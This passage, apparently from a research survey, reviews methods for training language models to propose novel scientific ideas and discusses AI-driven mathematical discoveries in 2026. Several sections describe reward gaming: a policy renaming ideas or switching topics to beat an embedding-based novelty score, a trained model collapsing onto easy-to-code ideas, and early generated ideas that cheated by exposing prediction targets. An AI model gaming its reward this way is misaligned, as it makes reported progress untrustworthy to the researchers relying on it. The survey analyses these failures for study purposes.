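The untrained model's 24.1% slightly overstates its variety, because it comes from fewer valid outputs and a smaller set has fewer repeats. Ordinary online training still reduced the average number of distinct answers from about 1,100 to 850, even though the number of valid outputs more than doubled. The reward didn't favor any name over another, so neither typicality bias nor the formula for the best policy explains the drop. Lanchantin and colleagues explain that as the outputs become less varied, so do the pairs the policy trains on next. This is a drawback of collecting fresh feedback, which otherwise has the best record against over-optimization.

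They also trained models to list five words for a story with a given title, using 5,000 titles. With the 30% setting, DivPO's output was 74.6% more diverse than that of ordinary preference training and scored 6.4% lower for quality. It was better than the untrained model's output on both measures. For full stories, the widest setting produced 30% more distinct words than ordinary training and a quality score about 7% lower. A reward model judged the quality, so these results don't show whether readers would have liked the stories.

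### Giving original winners more weight

Ismayilzada, Laverghetta and colleagues (2025), in *Creative Preference Optimization*, kept the winners that people had chosen but gave more weight to pairs with an original winner. They began with direct preference optimization, which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, and multiplied each pair's loss by:

λ₁ × diversity + λ₂ × novelty + λ₃ × surprise + λ₄ × quality

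The four scores describe the winning output, and developers choose the λ weights. If the aftershock idea wins one pair with a total of 1.8 and the DNA idea wins another with 0.6, the first pair counts three times as much in training. Diversity measures how far the output is from other preferred answers to the same request. Surprise measures how low a probability a language model assigns to the output's wording. Novelty is based on the distances between words within the answer, so it doesn't show whether anyone has had the idea before.

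The researchers made the training data, 42,058 English preference pairs, from a collection of more than 200,000 human responses to psychologists' creativity tests. About 40% of the pairs involved hypotheses, research questions or experiments, but the problems were everyday puzzles. In one, people had to explain why a field was full of large holes. A highly rated answer was "the holes are for animals giving birth", which is original but unlikely. Training on such ratings rewards imaginative answers almost regardless of whether they are true.

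The trained models produced more novel, diverse and surprising outputs than several leading models, according to the same automatic measures used to weight the training. Ismayilzada and colleagues report little loss of quality, but adding the quality score reduced the gains in originality. In 320 comparisons, people found the version trained for novelty, diversity and surprise more creative than GPT-4o and the other models tested. Those comparisons covered only four unfinished sentences, and the researchers had used the automatic scores to select each model's best answers. On a separate benchmark, the new models' answers were more novel but slightly lower in quality than those of a version trained only to imitate good answers.

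The surprise score measures only how improbable a text is, so rewarding it also led to some strange writing. When asked to finish a sentence about what "we" did at a sleepover, the model trained for surprise wrote "Operate on each other to implant a permanent adrenaline gland."

*Thinking Outside the (Gray) Box* trained one small Llama model using its score for value and originality as a reward. The model's outputs became more novel on a general benchmark, with no clear change in quality. Adding a KL penalty kept the model closer to where it started and reduced the gains.

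### Rewarding distance from existing papers

One experiment did reward originality in scientific ideas. *Probing Scientific General Intelligence of LLMs with Scientist-Aligned Workflows* (2025) introduced SGI-Bench, a set of scientific tasks, and used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B to write more novel ideas. For each request, a program searched for four related papers and compared their embeddings with those of eight new ideas. Each idea received this score, with anything below 0 or above 10 cut off:

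novelty = 10 × (1 − average similarity to the four papers)

An idea earned 1 point if it scored above 5, which means an average similarity below 0.5, and another point if it was in the right format. The scoring required no human ratings. The model's average novelty score on the benchmark rose from 49.4 to 62.1.

In a published example about predicting the 3D structure of RNA, the untrained model combined two standard techniques, while the trained model proposed a "dual-branch transformer", a "differentiable physics engine" and a module for estimating uncertainty. The trained model's answer is more specific, but it also contains more impressive terms, and no expert checked whether the design was new or would work.

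A policy can earn this reward without producing a better idea. Suppose the aftershock idea has an average similarity of 0.57 to four papers on malaria relapse, so it scores 4.3 and earns no novelty point. The policy could rename it "rupture-cascade decomposition of febrile episodes", which might lower the similarity to 0.47 and earn the point for the same idea. It could also propose pricing government bonds with wavelets, which is almost unrelated to the papers and might score 8. If these embeddings behave like those in Schaeffer and colleagues' study, where different ideas on one topic typically had a similarity of about 0.7, changing the subject is the easiest way to get below 0.5. Once an idea has passed the cutoff, though, moving further from the papers earns nothing more.

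The benchmark might not reveal such tricks. *DeepInnovator* (2026) explains that half of SGI-Bench's novelty score also measures distance from the literature, while the other half comes from an AI judge that compares the idea with a reference answer. The whole 12.7-point gain could therefore come from a rise of about 25 points in the distance half, with no improvement in the judge's score. The researchers didn't report whether the ideas became less feasible or effective, but they warn that rewarding novelty alone may produce implausible ideas, and they recommend adding rewards for rigor and feasibility.

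The earlier work by Li and colleagues gives better evidence of a trade-off between novelty and feasibility. Turning up its novelty control lowered feasibility by more than it raised novelty. The other training methods showed gains in inventing people, writing stories and everyday creativity tests, where an idea doesn't have to be true. We don't yet know how much of those gains would carry over to science.

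DivPO looks the easiest to adapt to the proposal, because it needs no extra ratings. Experts would mark snippets as usual, and developers would pair the rarest marked snippet with the most common unmarked one. The experts' own marks would be best for this, since a reward model is least reliable on unusual snippets and could easily score a bizarre idea as a good one.

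## Discoveries made when a proof or an experiment gives the reward

A verifiable reward comes from a check instead of a prediction of what an expert would think. Its main attraction is that a proof checker accepts a bizarre proof as readily as a conventional one if every step follows. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard form, in which a program compares the model's final answer with a known one, or runs its code against tests, and returns 1 if the result is entirely right and 0 if it isn't. Other checks return a graded score, such as how fast a program runs. The policy trains on these numbers as it would on a reward model's scores, often with GRPO.

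When a proof or an experiment gives the reward, a correct idea earns it even if experts expected the idea to be wrong. In 2007 Scott Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg posed a question about which operations a quantum computer could perform efficiently with the right outside help. An OpenAI model answered it in 2026, and the answer was the opposite of what most specialists expected, according to *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026). In the survey by Bao and colleagues, scientists gave far more weight to an idea's probability than to its novelty, so a reward model trained on their willingness to pursue ideas would probably have given this answer a low score.

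For the aftershock idea, the reward could be the share of known relapses and reinfections that the method classifies correctly. A method that gets 90% right would earn 0.9, even if malaria specialists had thought seismology was irrelevant. But the score doesn't measure whether doctors need such a method. Similarly, a proof checker gives a proof of a trivial theorem the same reward of 1 as a proof of a famous conjecture, so people or models still have to choose the problems.

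### Whether this training adds ability

Researchers disagree about whether training on verifiable rewards teaches a model anything new. They mostly argue about pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts, so a large k reveals solutions that a model can produce but rarely does.

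Yue and colleagues compared models before and after training. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt at each, but the base models solved more when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that training had only made some of the models' existing solutions more likely and others less likely. This fits the earlier result that training mostly reweights what the starting model could already write. But learning from a stronger model's solutions did extend what a model could solve.

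In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) tracked which questions models could solve before and after training, mostly with thousands of attempts at each. For one small model that had gone through unusually long training, the base and trained versions both solved 2,388 questions, only the base model solved another 175, and only the trained model solved another 48. Sharpening can still be very useful. On a set of hard graph-coloring puzzles, training raised first-attempt success from 12% to 96%, although both versions solved every puzzle given 2,048 attempts.

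Critics reply that pass@k also counts lucky guesses. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, counted a problem as solved only if an AI judge also found the reasoning correct. By this measure, the trained model they tested stayed ahead of its base model at every k up to 1,024. They also proved that GRPO favors sound reasoning even though it rewards only the answer, as long as sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often than unsound reasoning does. For example, if 10% of attempts use sound reasoning and get the right answer 90% of the time, while the rest get it 20% of the time, the average reward is 0.27. A sound attempt then has an average advantage of about +1.4, and an unsound one about −0.16.

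Lucky guesses can't explain all of the base model's correct answers, though. Yue and colleagues read its reasoning on 25 questions that it rarely got right, and found at least one sound solution to 24 of them. They also saw base models overtake trained ones on programming tasks, where a wrong program is unlikely to pass every test.

A controlled experiment explains much of the disagreement. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained small models from scratch on artificial arithmetic problems, so they knew exactly what the training data contained. Pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 steps. On problems in that range, reinforcement learning improved only the success rate on the first attempt. But when reinforcement learning used problems with 11 to 14 steps, which the models could occasionally solve, the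 models also solved more of the longer problems within 128 attempts. These gains disappeared when the problems used for reinforcement learning were far too hard.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain why very hard problems don't help. If every attempt in a GRPO group fails, every reward equals the group's average of 0, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing. Before each of three rounds of reinforcement learning, they showed the model about 20 problems near the limit of its ability, with a stronger model's solutions. The share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose 9.8 percentage points above the base models' level, whereas ordinary training lowered it by 0.5 points. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports a similar limit. Reinforcement learning extended a model's skill at chaining two subproblems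 to chains of three to five, but only if the model had already seen examples of chaining.

Some researchers still favor the sharpening explanation. Bangera and Gupta (2026) argue for it in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, based on a study of a 1-billion-parameter model. However, the share of problems that model solved within 256 attempts rose slightly, from 94.5% to 96.9%.

The dispute matters less for scientific discovery than it might seem, because an idea that the base model could already produce can still be new to the literature. Making such ideas common enough to find would be valuable. Groups in which every attempt fails are a bigger obstacle, since nearly all attempts at an open problem fail.

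### When experiments score the ideas

After finding that experts' ratings of untested ideas barely predicted how the projects turned out, part of the same Stanford group built a system to carry out such projects automatically. The system, described in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026), takes an idea in ordinary language, has a language model write the code, runs the experiment and returns the result as a score.

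They chose two problems in AI research. One was to improve a GRPO program that trains a small model to solve math problems, and the other was to train a small language model faster. In the first method they tested, called evolutionary search, the models that propose ideas don't change, but their prompts do. The first batch of ideas is entirely new. In the next batch, half the ideas combine the strengths of earlier successes and half try something different, and later batches contain more and more combinations. After ten rounds, the results were:

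| | Math accuracy after training | Time to train the language model |
|---|---|---|
| Original program | 48.0% | 35.9 minutes |
| Best idea from the search | 69.4% | 19.7 minutes |
| Best human result | 68.8% | 2.1 minutes |

The best human result for math came from a student in a Stanford course, and the best human training time came from a public competition. With the same number of ideas, the search also did much better than a model that proposed all its ideas independently. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 69.4% by finding that a simpler training rule than GRPO worked better in this setup and then carefully tuning its settings, which wasn't a very deep idea. Of the three models tested, only Claude Opus 4.5 kept finding better ideas as the search went on.

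Si and colleagues then used the experimental results as a reward to train Qwen3-30B to propose ideas. On the math problem, the average score rose from 25.3% to 34.3% over 40 rounds, but the best score in each round did not trend upward. Both averages are below the original program's 48.0%, largely because an idea scored 0 if its code failed. The model could therefore raise its average by proposing ideas that were easy to program. On the language-model problem, two simple changes made up 51 of 128 ideas at the start and 119 of 128 at the end. The model also wrote less reasoning before each idea, probably because ideas that followed longer reasoning failed more often.

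This is mode collapse again, and here the reward encourages it. Suppose a safe idea always scores 0.50, while a bold one scores 0.70 one time in ten and 0 otherwise. The averages are 0.50 and 0.07, so ordinary training favors the safe idea. But a researcher who can run 128 experiments and needs only one success should try a bold idea every time, because at least one is almost certain to score 0.70.

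An experiment can also misjudge an idea. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 programmed its own ideas for the math problem, 84% of them ran, but when GPT-5 programmed the same ideas, only 42% did. Many good ideas could therefore score 0 only because their code failed to run. Some ideas during early development also amounted to cheating, because they let the language model see the words it was supposed to predict. The researchers changed the final test to make this impossible.

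### Training for the single best result

Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, changed the objective to favor the best result. Their method, TTT-Discover, trains a model on just one problem and keeps only the best solution it ever finds. In place of the average reward, it maximizes:

log of the average of e^(c × reward)

When c is small, this behaves like the ordinary average, and as c grows, the highest rewards count for more. With c at 20, the safe idea in the example above is worth 10 and the bold one about 11.7, so training favors the bold one. TTT-Discover adjusts c during training, because a large value makes early training unstable. It also starts new attempts from earlier solutions, preferring those that have led to the best single result over those whose results have the best average.

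Each run of TTT-Discover used an open model, made 25,600 attempts and cost about $500. The method set records on almost every problem the researchers tried. It cut the running time of a program for graphics chips from 1,371 to 1,161 microseconds and raised the score on a task of removing noise from single-cell data from 0.64 to 0.71. It also lowered the best known bound in one of Erdős's problems from 0.380924 to 0.380876. All of these problems have graded scores, which let a model learn from small improvements. A model gets much less feedback when a proof is only marked right or wrong.

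A later method comes closer to training on snippets. In *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026), a small model suggests a change to an existing solution in general terms, and a larger model carries it out. Only the small model is trained, with the test score as its reward. In the proposal, experts could add their own ideas at the first step without having to program them.

### Mathematical discoveries of 2026

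In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the number can't grow much faster than n, and for nearly 80 years nobody found an arrangement that did much better than a suitably scaled square grid. OpenAI (2026) announced in May that one of its models had disproved the conjecture by constructing arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) such pairs, for some fixed δ > 0 and infinitely many values of n. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014.

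The model found the proof by connecting two fields. Erdős's grid is based on a simple extension of the whole numbers, and the model replaced that extension with more complicated ones from algebraic number theory. Specialists in that field knew the necessary tools well, but mathematicians were surprised that the tools applied to a question about points in a plane. The proposal asks experts to reward this kind of connection. The mathematician Thomas Bloom gave "a moderated yes" to the question of whether the proof had improved people's understanding of the subject.

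In October, OpenAI released 372 more results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimization problems, no efficient method can do even slightly better than a standard approximation, unless much harder problems also turn out to be easy. The proof comes with a certificate for Lean, a program that checks proofs. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for many years, told Aaronson that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code". She could not read the write-up without AI help and found many of its citations irrelevant.

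An expert who read this proof quickly might well have rejected it, so checking it was much more useful here than rating it. But almost nobody understood the proofs yet when Aaronson wrote about the results, so a proof can be new and correct before it helps anyone understand the subject.

OpenAI has disclosed only part of how it trained its models and selected these results. The model behind the unit distance result was general-purpose, not trained specifically for mathematics, and OpenAI found the proof while testing the model on a collection of Erdős problems. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that almost all of the 372 results came from a single agent and a single prompt.

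Less is known about the failures. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) calls an earlier set of ten results a selection. Willison (2026) notes that OpenAI said each result cost less than $2,000 but didn't say how many other problems it had spent that much on without success. Noam Brown of OpenAI confirmed that there were some such problems, in a comment quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. OpenAI's *first proof submissions* says that in another effort, people chose the best of a few attempts at some problems.

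When OpenAI announced the unit distance result, it didn't describe the rewards used in training. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, OpenAI's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad said it had used general-purpose reinforcement learning on hard-to-verify tasks for an earlier model, without formal proof checkers. The discoveries show that models can now produce new mathematics that passes a strict check, but such checks may not have supplied the training reward.

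### Quick and slow checks

If quick checks were all that AI needed, progress should have sped up wherever they exist. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, tested this in August 2026 in *How much has discovery accelerated?* by comparing public records from before and after the start of the year:

| Field | What changed in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Software vulnerabilities | Sharp acceleration: 39 reported in OpenSSL, a security library, by early August, compared with 6 in all of 2025 |
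| Mathematics | Some acceleration, including three AI-assisted solutions from well-known lists of open problems |
| Optimization | No clear acceleration in any of seven series, such as chess programs and data compression |

All three fields have fairly quick checks, so quick checks can't be enough on their own. METR suggests that spending, difficulty, secrecy and the quality of the records may explain the differences. The lack of acceleration in optimization is especially puzzling given that TTT-Discover set records cheaply. One of the seven series, which tracks the exponent in the number of operations needed to multiply large matrices, has since dropped sharply. Six improvements after 2010 had lowered the exponent by only 0.0024, to about 2.371. OpenAI's October results lowered it to 2.25, a drop about fifty times as large.

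The vulnerability records also show that a correct discovery may not be an important one. In cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, 12 of the 15 vulnerabilities credited to AI were of low severity, compared with 10 of the other 21. Across all software, the number of reported vulnerabilities rose 45% in the first half of 2026 over the previous six months, while the number known to have been exploited rose only 10%. Attacks can come long after a discovery, so the second figure may still rise.

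Most of biology, chemistry and physics has no such score, and METR points out that scientists in these fields mostly judge each other's work on qualitative grounds. In Google's Co-Scientist, the subject of a 2026 paper in *Nature*, AI judges rank the system's ideas and researchers test some of them in the laboratory. A successful test is much better evidence for an idea than its rank. But researchers can't tell whether the ranking is any good by testing only a few of the highest-ranked ideas, because they also need to know how many of the others would have worked. If three of the top ten work, the ranking is excellent when only 1% of the others would have worked, and useless when 30% would have.

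### Where expert ratings can still help

Mathematicians had already helped with the mathematical discoveries by deciding, over decades, that the unit distance problem and the Unique Games Conjecture were worth solving. METR warns that a simple prompt can hide this expertise. Models seem weaker at this kind of judgment. In November 2026, the research group Epoch AI tested recent models on its own research tasks and found that they struggled to pick out the key findings and often reused existing ideas.

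Developers could therefore ask experts how much an idea would matter if it were true, and leave its truth to the check. A simple way to combine them is to multiply the two scores:

reward = importance × result of the check

If experts rate the aftershock method 8 for importance and it passes its test, it earns a reward of 8. A trivial result that passes might earn 1, and an exciting idea that fails earns 0. This reward would still teach the policy to exploit experts' mistakes about importance, but the policy could no longer earn anything with an idea that only sounds true.

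A system can also use ratings to choose which ideas to test when testing them all would take too many resources. *AlphaResearch*, the system by Yu and colleagues described earlier, used predicted review scores this way and beat the best known human results on two of its eight problems. However, the ideas its filter rejected would have run successfully about as often as those it kept.

How much such a filter helps depends on its accuracy. Suppose 1 snippet in 100 is a real insight and a laboratory can run 20 tests. Testing 20 snippets chosen at random finds 0.2 real insights on average. If expert approval multiplies the odds by 1.5, as in the pessimistic example earlier, testing 20 approved snippets finds 0.3. If it multiplies the odds by 18, testing 20 finds about 3.

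To learn which case applies, the laboratory could spend 15 of its tests on approved snippets and 5 on random ones from the rest. It would need to repeat this over many batches, because real insights are rare in both groups. The results could then serve as new labels for the reward model, including for ideas the experts had rejected.
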